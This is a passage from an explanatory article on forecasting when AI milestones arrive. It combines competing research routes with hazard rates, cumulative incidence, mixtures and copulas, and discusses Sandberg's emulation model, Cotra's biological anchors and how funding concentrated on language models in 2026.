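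So the predicted plateau had not appeared by November, although four or five months is a short test. The weakness in judgement partly supports the idea that abilities improve at different rates, but it is not the levelling-off in horizons that the paper projected. Ge and colleagues also predicted a plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen", but did not define a breakthrough in advance, so a defender could now say that AI-assisted research was one.

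The forecaster can allow for a plateau without believing in any particular curve. Suppose she gives a 15% chance that route A levels off permanently below the threshold. She then spreads the other 85% across her nine arrival times, so the stand-alone probability never rises above 85%. The median moves only from 7 years to 7.5, but the chance that route A still hasn't reached the threshold after fourteen years rises from zero to 15%.

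### Waiting for the last component

Brain emulation has no time horizon to extrapolate, because nobody has emulated even part of a human mind. But researchers can say what it would take. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a forecast on the principle that a route which needs several things arrives with the last of them. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios, each in the following way:

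1. Draw at random the level of detail that an emulation needs, and a budget for computing of between $1 million and $1 billion. Find the year when computers become cheap enough, using a curve for computing power that eventually levels off.
2. Draw a year within the next thirty when serious scanning research begins, and add a delay of around ten years, give or take ten, for scanning to succeed.
3. From the same starting year, draw a more uncertain delay for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model.
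4. Take the latest of the three dates.

In symbols, T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience). For competing routes the forecaster takes the minimum instead.

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of data on computing costs:

| Result | Main data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of those dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
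| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |

The older data give an earlier median arrival date for emulation but a much lower chance that it ever arrives. The median covers only scenarios in which emulation arrives, and pessimistic assumptions about hardware remove many late arrivals by turning them into failures. With the main data, the overall chance of emulation reaches 50% only in the early 2070s, because 20% of scenarios never produce it, while the older data keep that chance below 50% throughout. Forecasters who quote a median conditional on arrival should also give the share of scenarios in which emulation never arrives.

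Even the 20% covers only hardware. Sandberg assumed that the neuroscience problems can be solved, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that they can't. He described the results as largely a combination of his own guesses and advised readers to be very skeptical of them.

The model is now mainly of historical interest, and the likely bottleneck has moved from computing power to scanning and neuroscience. Rough recent estimates suggest that a human emulation running in real time might need 10,000 to 40,000 leading AI chips, out of many millions in the world. Researchers finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but nobody has yet done the same for a mouse. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal, a worm, reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. Scanning a brain finely enough to show every synapse destroys the tissue, so researchers can't watch the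 same synapses change as an animal learns. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on emulation, and most of those who have compared it with other kinds of AI expect the others to reach human level first.

A component forecast comes out too early if the list omits something necessary, and too late if it includes something developers could do without. The forecast also depends on how the components are related. If three components each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050 and are independent, the chance that all three will be ready by then is 12.5%. If all three depend on the same funding decision, that chance could be as high as 50%. Sandberg's dates for scanning and neuroscience are partly linked because they share a starting year, but he left out the likely effect of better scans on neuroscience.

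### Multiplying the steps

A 2023 essay estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, meaning AI that could do nearly any human task cheaply enough to compete with human workers. It multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, including 60% for inventing suitable algorithms, 40% for finding a way to train them fast enough, and 16% for getting running costs below $25 an hour. Multiplying these three gives 3.8%, and the remaining steps reduce that to 0.4%.

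A product of many probabilities is very sensitive to small errors in each one. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic at every step will be far too pessimistic overall, even though each estimate looks reasonable.

One critic objected that success in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. He compared the essay's method to a mistake about five random quantities, each with a 1 in 2 chance of being above average. Multiplying those chances gives 1 in 32, but the chance that the sum is above average is 1 in 2, because a high value can offset a low one. Similarly, algorithms much more efficient than the brain would make expensive chips less of an obstacle. He later conceded that the essay had considered such algorithms in its estimate of running costs, though he still found the method needlessly demanding.

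The authors replied that their numbers were conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. They agreed that multiplying unconditional probabilities would be a mistake, and said that their unconditional figures for some steps were far lower. Their answer is good in principle, because the product of conditional probabilities is exactly the chance that all the steps succeed, however strongly the steps depend on one another. But conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge the last step, a forecaster has to picture a world where every earlier step has succeeded, and in that world very capable AI might already be helping with chips and robots.

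They also denied that they had neglected parallel routes. Whether that defence works depends on how they worded each step, because a step that names one method leaves out every other way past the same obstacle. "Somebody invents suitable algorithms" covers every approach, so the 60% can include routes nobody has thought of. The training step was narrower because it required methods of learning in parallel that have no real human counterpart. The critic answered that learning at a human pace might be enough. People can learn to do research after twenty years of experience, and an AI running ten times faster would get the same experience in two years.

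With a fixed deadline, the time left for each step also depends on when earlier steps finish. The authors acknowledged that the training step depended heavily on when the algorithms arrived, since an invention in the late 2030s would leave only a few years for training. Giving each step a single probability obscures this dependence, whereas sampling dates, as Sandberg did, keeps track of the time left.

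For route B in the running example, the forecaster might use two steps. She gives a 50% chance that researchers find the new learning method and develop it far enough to test at scale within ten years. If they do, she gives a 66% chance that it reaches the milestone within the same ten years. The product is 33%, which matches the constant hazard of 0.04. The unconditional chance of the second step is already 33%, because it can't happen without the first. Multiplying that by 50% would count the first step twice and give 17%. She would then repeat the exercise for five and twenty years, because one deadline gives only one point on the curve.

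## Combining the routes into one forecast

The forecaster now has a stand-alone probability curve for each route and wants a single forecast. Leave the halt aside for now, so that the running example has only route A, with a hazard of 0.10 a year, and route B, with a hazard of 0.04. Assume too that the routes are independent, meaning that learning one route's date would tell her nothing about the other's. (Real routes usually affect one another.)

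### The date of the first arrival

The fastest route sets the date, so the date of first arrival is the minimum of the route dates:

T = min(T_A, T_B)

The easiest way to use this rule is to ask for the chance that nothing has happened yet. Nobody has reached the milestone by year t only if route A has not succeeded and route B has not succeeded either. For independent routes, the forecaster multiplies the two chances:

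S(t) = (1 − G_A(t)) × (1 − G_B(t)) = exp(−0.10 t) × exp(−0.04 t) = exp(−0.14 t)

The hazards add because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The combined hazard is 0.14 a year, so the median is 0.693 / 0.14, or 5.0 years, compared with 6.9 for route A alone. Route B alone would take about seventeen years to reach a 50% chance of success, but including it brings the median forward by nearly two years. After ten years S is 25%, so the chance that at least one route has succeeded is 75%.

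Shen and Chen show that the rule also works for any number of hazards that vary over time. The forecaster totals each hazard as she did for a single route, then adds the totals. This holds even for routes that are not independent, provided the hazards are route-specific. But independence matters here because she took her hazards from stand-alone curves.

### Which route comes first

For route k to come first at a particular moment, nothing can have happened before then, and route k has to succeed at that moment. The chance of the first is S(u), and the chance of the second, over a short interval du, is h_k(u) du. Multiplying them and adding up all the moments until t gives the cumulative incidence:

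F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(u) S(u) du

With constant hazards this reduces to the route's share of the total hazard, multiplied by the chance that either route has arrived:

F_A(t) = (0.10 / 0.14) × (1 − exp(−0.14 t))

Route A has a 53.8% chance of reaching the milestone first by year ten, and route B has a 21.5% chance, so the chance that one of them has reached it by then is 75.3%. With no time limit, route A has a 5 in 7 (71%) chance of being first.

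A spreadsheet can do the same sum with one row per year:

1. Start the row with the probability that nothing has happened yet, which is 100% in the first year.
2. Add the year's hazards to get H, and multiply the starting probability by 1 − exp(−H). This is the chance that the first arrival comes in that year.
3. Divide that chance between the routes in proportion to their hazards.
4. Subtract it from the starting probability and carry the remainder down to the next row.

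| Year | Nothing yet at the start | A first, this year | B first, this year | A first, total so far | B first, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 86.9% | 8.1% | 3.2% | 17.4% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 7.1% | 2.8% | 24.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 36.0% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 53.8% | 21.5% |

Statisticians apply the same sum to observed failures and call it the Aalen-Johansen estimator. Shen and Chen define it by multiplying the share of surviving units that fail in a given way at each step by the chance of having survived until then, and adding up the results. For the 30 machines described earlier, the calculation for mode w is 0% × 100% + 10% × 67% + 33% × 50%, which gives 23%, the share that wore out.

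### Why 63% and 33% do not make 96%

It is tempting to add the two stand-alone figures for year ten and report a 96% chance of success. The mistake is easier to see if the forecaster imagines that both routes carry on after the first success, and sorts the possible futures by what each would have achieved within ten years:

| Within ten years | Probability | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
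| Only A would succeed | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Only B would succeed | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Both would succeed | 20.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| Neither would succeed | 24.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 53.8% | 21.5% |

Adding 63% and 33% counts the third row twice. The error is small only when both probabilities are small, which is probably why people can add them for short deadlines without much trouble.

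Each route's ten-year probability is enough to calculate the 75% chance that at least one succeeds within ten years, but not the chance that a particular route comes first. If route A's hazard rises from 0.05 to 0.15 after five years, as in the earlier version, the combined chance is still 75%. But the chance that A is first falls from 54% to 51%, and the chance that B is first rises from 22% to 24%, because A is less likely to succeed in the first five years. The median moves from 5.0 years to 6.3.

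If the curves come from a simulation, as Sandberg's did for brain emulation, the forecaster doesn't need to calculate hazard rates. She draws one date for each route, keeps the earliest, notes its route, and repeats this a few thousand times.

### When to average instead

A mixture forecast is an average of several date forecasts, weighted by how likely each is to be right. It suits rival hypotheses of which only one is true. When several routes could each succeed, forecasters need the minimum instead, which is the earliest date on which any route succeeds. People often use a mixture here by mistake, since both methods start with a list of dates and a sense of how plausible each one is.

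Suppose two engineers disagree about what a month of unaided software work requires. One thinks larger models will be enough and puts the hazard at 0.10 a year. The other thinks the work needs a kind of long-term memory that nobody has invented, and puts it at 0.04. Their claims compete, so if the first engineer is right, the second's hazard doesn't add to the chance of success. If the forecaster gives the two views weights of 5/7 and 2/7, which match the two routes' shares of the total hazard to make comparison easy, the chance of success by year ten is 5/7 × 63% + 2/7 × 33%, or 55%.

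| | Minimum of two routes | Mixture of two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within ten years | 75% | 55% |
| Median | 5.0 years | 8.7 years |
| Hazard at the start | 0.14 | 0.083 |
| Hazard after ten years without success | 0.14 | 0.075 |

A mixture gives a chance of success by any date that lies between the chances its components give. A minimum gives a chance at least as high as that of the best single route. Adding a slow route to a minimum therefore can't make the forecast later, but adding a slow hypothesis to a mixture does. The mixture's hazard also falls over time, even though each engineer thinks the hazard is constant. Ten years of failure are less likely under the first engineer's estimate than under the second's, so the weight on the first drops from 71% to 58%.

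The forecaster can usually tell which case she is in by supposing that one forecast is exactly right and asking whether the other must then be wrong. Current methods could need seven years while a new learning method needs only four, so those two forecasts can both be right. But if one engineer says larger models will be enough and another says the milestone requires a new kind of memory, they can't both be right.

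Many forecasts need both operations. The nine arrival times for route A in the previous section were a mixture, because only one of the three thresholds can be the true one. The forecaster should average over such hypotheses within a route and then take the minimum across routes. If a hypothesis affects several routes, for example that the milestone is easier than it looks, she should instead take the minimum under each hypothesis and then average the results.

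Epoch AI's review of published forecasts, with figures from 2022, treated a separate route as if it were a rival model. Staff weighted five forecasting models by how likely they thought each one's assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and the average gave a 27% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050. Averaging is reasonable for four of the models, which are rival attempts to date the same event, but the fifth, Sandberg's model of brain emulation, covers a separate route. It had a weight of 0.03, so its 25% chance by 2050 added less than one percentage point to the average. Because it gave only a 1% chance by 2030, including it slightly lowered the average for that year, even though research on emulation would not delay the other routes.

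Treating emulation as an independent route with a 25% chance of arriving by 2050 would raise the total from 27% to about 45%. Few people would believe that total, given how skeptical Sandberg was of his own numbers. A skeptic should reduce the 25% before combining it, not average it in. If she thinks emulation has a 5% chance by 2050, the total becomes 31%. Epoch AI noticed the problem, pointing out in its review that transformative AI does not require emulation, and suggested reading the emulation dates as a bound that applies if other methods fail or are very slow.

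### Biological anchors: routes or hypotheses?

The best-known mixture forecast in AI is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate the arrival date of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much.

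She had no direct way to answer the first part, so she used the human brain as a guide. For a network of roughly brain size, her formula was

training computation = F × H × K P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, which she put at about 10^16 arithmetic operations. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of seconds of experience before the model gets feedback on how well it did. K P^α is the number of these periods it needs for training, which grows with its number of adjustable parameters P (about 3 × 10^14). The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that learns from each word it predicts gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years. Making the horizon a thousand times longer multiplies the computation needed for training by a thousand.

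She therefore used three versions of the network estimate and added three others. In the table, the weights are Cotra's and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
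| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

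For the second part, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Her combined forecast was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The total could not pass 90% because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough.

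Cotra's anchors should be combined as a mixture because they are rival hypotheses about a single amount, the *least* computation that would be enough. Each weight is her probability that the anchor describes that amount. Any training run whose computation falls in an anchor's range counts as a success for that anchor, whatever method the run uses. Taking the minimum of their arrival times would be correct if the anchors were separate routes, with "evolution" meaning a project to simulate natural selection and "lifetime" a project to build a machine that learns like a child, since each project could succeed without the other.

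Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% because she thought there was about a 90% chance that it or something cheaper would work, and about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or something cheaper would. A budget the size of the evolution anchor is very likely to be enough, but unlikely to be the smallest that is enough. The 90% is much like a stand-alone probability and the 10% much like a cumulative incidence, with computation in place of time. Treating the six weights as the success rates of independent projects would give a 63% chance that at least one works, well below Cotra's 90%.

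Cotra also adjusted her mixture for past failures. Some anchors gave a fair chance that transformative AI needed no more computation than DeepMind had already used, at a cost of about $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. She cut off the low end of every distribution, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and she took the removed probability into account when she set the weights. The same reasoning shifted weight away from the first engineer after ten years of failure.

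The weights affect the probabilities for the early years more than they affect the median. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said that equal weights gave a similar median but quite different chances for the next five or ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog review, shifted weight towards the lifetime and evolution anchors, dropped the long-horizon one and changed several other assumptions, which moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

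The anchors may be hypotheses, but the whole model describes a single route, training one very large neural network. Cotra told Filan that she used this as a proxy. Several specialized models, helped by some hand-written code, might transform the economy sooner, while a shortage of training data might delay the single model. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accordingly treated the framework as a way to bound the date. To forecast first arrival, Cotra would have needed to combine the model with the other routes. If those together had, say, an independent 20% chance by 2050, her 47% would have become 58%.

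Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the first general AI would probably come from a method researchers did not yet know, and that gradual gains in efficiency could not substitute for such a change. According to Astral Codex Ten, the natural reply is that the need for a new method could also make the date later, since deep learning might be a dead end and its replacement might take decades. Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to add a route to the forecast, which can only make the date earlier. The reply is a reason to be less confident in the route already included, which Cotra had allowed for by assigning 10% to "none of these". Both could be right, and the net effect depends on which adjustment is larger.

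Carl Shulman, an independent researcher quoted in the same review, argued that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with. If so, when the unknown route arrives also depends on Cotra's computing trends. Her median now looks too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, although many of her other assumptions held up.

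### The Uncertain Future

Eleven years before Cotra's report, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented a web application called The Uncertain Future. Users entered their beliefs about questions such as how long computing power would keep growing at its historical pace, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was. For each question, they drew a probability distribution next to a list of relevant experts' views. The application then calculated what those beliefs implied about when human-level AI would arrive.

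Besides routes, the beliefs covered competing events, such as a war, and background conditions, such as the growth of computing power, which makes some routes faster. To combine these beliefs, Rayhawk and colleagues used a continuous-time Bayesian network. An ordinary Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to the ones it influences. In the continuous-time version, each quantity can change at any moment, at a rate (its hazard) that depends on the current state of the quantities pointing to it. The rule that hazards add covers the simplest case, in which the only change is an arrival.

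A small network for the running example might have one background condition, whether computing power is still growing. Suppose the hazard of that growth ending is 0.05 a year, and route A's hazard drops from 0.10 to 0.02 when it ends. Route B does not depend on the growth, so its hazard stays at 0.04. The spreadsheet now tracks two probabilities, "nothing yet, computing still growing" and "nothing yet, growth over", and each year about 5% of the first moves to the second. By year ten, the chance that either route has succeeded is 70% instead of 75%. Route A's chance of having come first falls from 54% to 47%, and route B's rises from 22% to 23%.

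Many users found that the scenario they had thought of as the main one held only a minority of their total probability. Breaking a forecast up is useful here because people tend to be too confident in a story they can picture. Separating beliefs also helps two people who disagree about the date find out which belief is responsible. Someone who knows nothing about nuclear risk can accept the experts' figures for it and concentrate on what she does know.

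The project's users could change the numbers in the network but not the arrows, so they could not add an influence they thought the designers had left out. Rayhawk and colleagues described the project as an early trial with many simplifications, and their paper contains neither an overall forecast nor a test of accuracy. A network also needs a rate for every combination of conditions that matters, and for AI most of those rates would be guesses. A forecaster is probably better off starting with the two-route sum and adding a background condition only when it changes the forecast by more than her uncertainty about the hazards does.

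### Parallel research and research races

Economists have used the minimum rule for decades to study how much research is worth doing. Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that when nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, it can be worthwhile to start several in parallel and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. In the running example, adding route B raises the chance of success within ten years from 63% to 75%, which gives a rough idea of a second approach's value. The 12-point gain is much smaller than B's 33% chance of succeeding on its own, because A would also succeed in time in most futures where B does.

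It is also less than B's 22% chance of winning. The difference comes from futures in which B wins but A would still have reached the milestone within the ten years. A company backing B would count those wins in full. *Distributional Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper on contests, analyzes this gap in a patent race. Each firm has a random breakthrough date, which may be "never", and the earliest wins a prize that loses value at a rate r a year. A firm cares about winning the whole prize, but a planner acting for society cares only about how much sooner the discovery comes than it would have come from the firm's rivals.

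With constant hazards, a prize of 1 that arrives with hazard H is worth H / (H + r) today. At r = 0.05, route A alone is worth 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 to the planner, and both routes together are worth 0.14 / 0.19 = 0.74. Route B therefore adds 0.07 for the planner, but its backer expects 0.04 / 0.19 = 0.21, three times as much. On these numbers, a public funder who valued route B by its chance of coming first would overpay for it. If route A had a substantial chance of never succeeding, B would be worth more, because it would sometimes be the only route to succeed.

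*Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) credits Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) with starting the literature on patent races. In these models, each firm's breakthrough comes at a random time with a constant hazard, and a firm that spends more on research has a higher hazard and so a shorter expected wait. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard, the same ratio that gives route A 5 chances in 7. The paper also considers a deadline after which a breakthrough earns nothing. With constant hazards, a firm's chance of winning before the deadline is its cumulative incidence on that date.

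In these models, firms choose the hazard, partly in response to their rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) applies this idea to how far AI developers push the technology before they stop, when they profit from being ahead but share the risk of a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition could change the pace. (The "hazard" in Gan's title is the risk of catastrophe, not the chance of success.) In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months if they all follow a common rule for research effort. These figures depend heavily on the chosen inputs and don't indicate when that period begins, so the forecaster can't derive a hazard for route A from them.

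The forecaster should treat three labs pursuing current methods as one route with a single hazard of 0.10, because a flaw in the method would probably stop all three. If she based that figure on the labs' recent pace, it reflects a race between them, and she should lower it for any scenario in which they agree on a common limit. A promise by one lab to hold back would justify a much smaller change. In Gan's model, such a promise does not slow the race at all, because each of the other labs gains as much as before from speeding up.

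## Allowing for routes that affect one another

The combined forecast so far has treated the routes as independent. But teams working on different routes buy chips from the same suppliers, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers. These links can change both a route's own dates and how often the two routes succeed or fail together. The second effect is easy to miss, because a forecaster can get both stand-alone curves right and still combine them wrongly.

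The chance that at least one route succeeds by a given date is

P(A) + P(B) − P(both)

If the stand-alone forecasts stay fixed, anything that makes the routes more likely to succeed together raises P(both) and so lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. In the running example, A has a 63% chance of succeeding within ten years and B has a 33% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75% if the routes are independent, but it could be as low as 63%, if B succeeds only when A does, or as high as 96%, if they never both succeed.

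### Four kinds of link

A shortage of chips or electricity slows every route that needs a lot of computing, and a glut speeds them up. The routes' arrival dates therefore move together, so the first arrival tends to be later than a sum that treats the routes as independent would suggest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI that helps to build better AI, and includes a physical limit of this sort. In one scenario, the world has only 75% of the computing that a general AI needs when the software is ready. The scenario assumes that computing capacity grows by 25% a year, so the hardware takes a little over a year to catch up. A second route that needed as much computing would also have to wait.

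Competition for money and researchers usually has the opposite effect. Success on route A draws people away from route B, and a stall on route A may release them. If the separate forecasts for each route stay the same, dates that move in opposite directions make the first arrival earlier than it would be if the routes were independent. But the forecaster should check what budget her 0.04 for route B assumed. If she imagined route B with route A's budget, the figure is too high for a world where A still has the money. A stall on route A could also hurt route B, because investors who lost heavily on language models might leave AI altogether, and route B would then lose its funding when it was most needed.

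When ideas pass from one route to another, progress on either raises the hazard of both, which makes their arrival dates earlier and more alike. Suppose each unit of progress on a route leads to 0.6 units of further progress on that route and 0.5 on the other. Alone, each route's gains would fade, but together the routes produce 1.1 units of further progress for every unit, so the gains keep growing. Burtsev applies this reasoning to research organizations. In his model, three organizations that share freely reach general AI in 9.8 years, with 20% less research effort than the reference level. Three secretive labs at the reference level take 10.4 years, even though their internal feedback is stronger. All the inputs are illustrative.

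AI systems that do research have a similar effect. If route A's models become good research assistants before they reach the milestone, they can help the people working on route B. Otherwise, the people on both routes have to work without that help.

### One shared factor for both hazards

The simplest way to model a common influence is to multiply both hazards by the same unknown number Z. Statisticians call Z a *frailty* because in medicine it often stands for how frail a patient is. Here it stands for everything that could make both routes faster or slower than the forecaster expects, such as the supply of chips or the difficulty of the milestone.

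Let Z have a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with mean 1 and variance 1. This is a lot of uncertainty, with a 14% chance that both routes are more than twice as fast as she thought and about a 10% chance that both are less than a tenth as fast.

If she knew Z, the chance of no success would be exp(−Z H), where H is the hazard added up over the period. Averaging over the possible values of Z gives

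S = 1 / (1 + H)

For any other variance v, the formula is (1 + v H) raised to the power −1/v. Leaving the halt aside, the ten-year figures are:

| | H over ten years | No success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A alone | 1.0 | 1 / 2.0 = 50% | 50% |
| Route B alone | 0.4 | 1 / 1.4 = 71% | 29% |
| Either route, treated as independent | | 50% × 71% = 36% | 64% |
| Either route, with the shared factor | 1.4 | 1 / 2.4 = 42% | 58% |

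The ten-year chance falls from 75% to 64% because she is unsure how fast each route is, and slow values of Z lower the chance by more than fast values raise it. Correlation between the routes lowers it further, to 58%. The median is 7.1 years with the shared factor and 6.1 if she wrongly treats the two new curves as independent.

The shared factor Z multiplies both hazards equally, so route A still has 5 chances in 7 of coming first. But Z changes what the forecaster learns from waiting. After ten years without a success on either route, her average for Z should fall from 1 to 0.42, which lowers route B's hazard from 0.04 to 0.017.

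She has to choose the variance by judgement, because first arrivals alone aren't enough to estimate how strongly the routes are correlated. With a variance of 0.25, allowing for correlation would lower the figure only from 72% to 70%.

### Copulas and simulations

Adding Z changed the stand-alone forecasts, which is a nuisance if they already included the forecaster's uncertainty. A *copula* avoids this. It is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one and leaves each of them as it was. The gamma factor with variance 1 implies this one, a case of what statisticians call the Clayton copula:

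S = 1 / (1/S_A + 1/S_B − 1)

S_A and S_B are the chances that route A and route B, respectively, have not succeeded. The original figures, 36.8% and 67.0%, give S = 31%. The chance of at least one success within ten years is therefore 69% instead of 75%, and the median is 5.6 years instead of 5.0.

Copulas differ in which dates they link. This copula mostly links very late dates, which suits a forecaster who fears that the milestone is hard to reach by any route. A forecaster who expects AI research assistants to bring both routes forward in the same few years would need a copula that links early dates.

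Neither tool explains why the routes are linked. If the forecaster has a view on that, a simulation is usually better. She draws a scenario for computing and funding, sets each route's hazard to suit it, draws one date per route and keeps the earliest. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. Route A's hazard is 0.05 in one and 0.15 in the other, and route B's is 0.02 in one and 0.06 in the other. The stand-alone figures for ten years are then 59% and 32%, whichever way she pairs the hazards:

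| Link | At least one success within ten years | B succeeds in time, if A does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chip supply, so both are fast or both slow | 69% | 25% |
| None | 72% | 32% |
| Fixed research budget, so one is fast when the other is slow | 74% | 38% |

The link hardly matters to someone who only wants the date, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether to fund route B.

### A second route as insurance

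People often support a second route in case the first one fails, so the relevant figure is its chance of success if the first has failed. With the gamma factor, route B has a 29% chance of succeeding within ten years. If route A has not succeeded by then, B's chance is only 17%, because whatever held A back probably held B back too. Adding B raises the chance of at least one success by 8 percentage points, compared with 14 if the same two curves were independent.

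A backer who wants insurance should therefore look for a route that depends on different things from the others. Koene's *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024) makes this case for brain emulation. It starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI developers are making one-time gains by spending far more on each model. Aschenbrenner expects progress to slow once a computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, because spending then can't grow much faster than the economy. Koene adds that if AI is still below human level by then, the missing ideas may have to come from the brain.

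This is a good argument for insurance in principle, since scanning and neuroscience currently limit emulation more than chips do. But Koene's brain research could also supply ideas to other kinds of AI, and if it did so before scaling stalled, the routes would become more alike. Emulation would also protect poorly against a general collapse in research funding.

### Where the money has gone

Investors concentrated heavily on language models in 2026. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of the year. The two companies raised $227 billion in nine months, about a third of venture funding worldwide, according to Kommersant's *World venture capital hits a record* (2026).

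Some alternatives still raised a lot of money. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, complains that the industry has become a "monoculture" of language models. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion for models that learn from the physical world, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion for a system meant to discover all knowledge from its own experience, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Both approaches would probably count as route B.

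The total for such companies is hard to determine. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs that raised $23 billion over two years. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to Sina Finance's *When valuation becomes a recruiting tool* (2026). Leonis includes labs that build frontier models, robots and tools for science, so even its larger total is weak evidence about route B.

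A company isn't on route B just because it avoids language models, either. NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model* describes a system that doesn't use the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its makers built it to predict physical processes, so it is unlikely to do a month of software engineering.

### Did the boom delay a new method?

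The strongest claim of harm comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles to test how well machines handle unfamiliar problems. In June 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He argued that leading labs had stopped publishing their research, so ideas no longer spread, and that excitement about language models had drawn resources away from other AI research. He thought progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they were exploring more directions.

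Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made the second point more mildly on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues that concentrating on one design narrows the search and slows progress.

None of them measured the delay, and Chollet shows no calculation for his estimate of 5 to 10 years. His view of language models as an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI also looks weaker now. In 2024 he pointed to their poor results on ARC, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. A new method might still have reached that score sooner if more people had worked on finding one.

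Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that today's large computing budgets would shorten the wait for a new method. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. Labs now have the computing power, so they could quickly train a new design at full size. The essay accepts that leading labs won't risk a new method while language models keep improving, but predicts that they will try the available alternatives within a few months if progress stops.

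The essay also roughly estimates when the next idea as important as the transformer will arrive. The transformer is nine years old, so the essay puts the median wait at nine more years, with a 25% chance within three. A hazard of 1/9 a year, multiplied by the gamma factor above, gives exactly these figures. More researchers, and eventually AI researchers, could shorten the wait.

The two sides are mostly talking about different steps. Chollet is worried about finding the idea, while Astral Codex Ten discusses scaling it up. Sutskever noted that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips, so large budgets may do little to help find an idea. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the transformer won people over only as it succeeded at increasing scale, and asked how a small lab with fifty ideas would know which to back. That makes large budgets useful for scaling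 an idea up.

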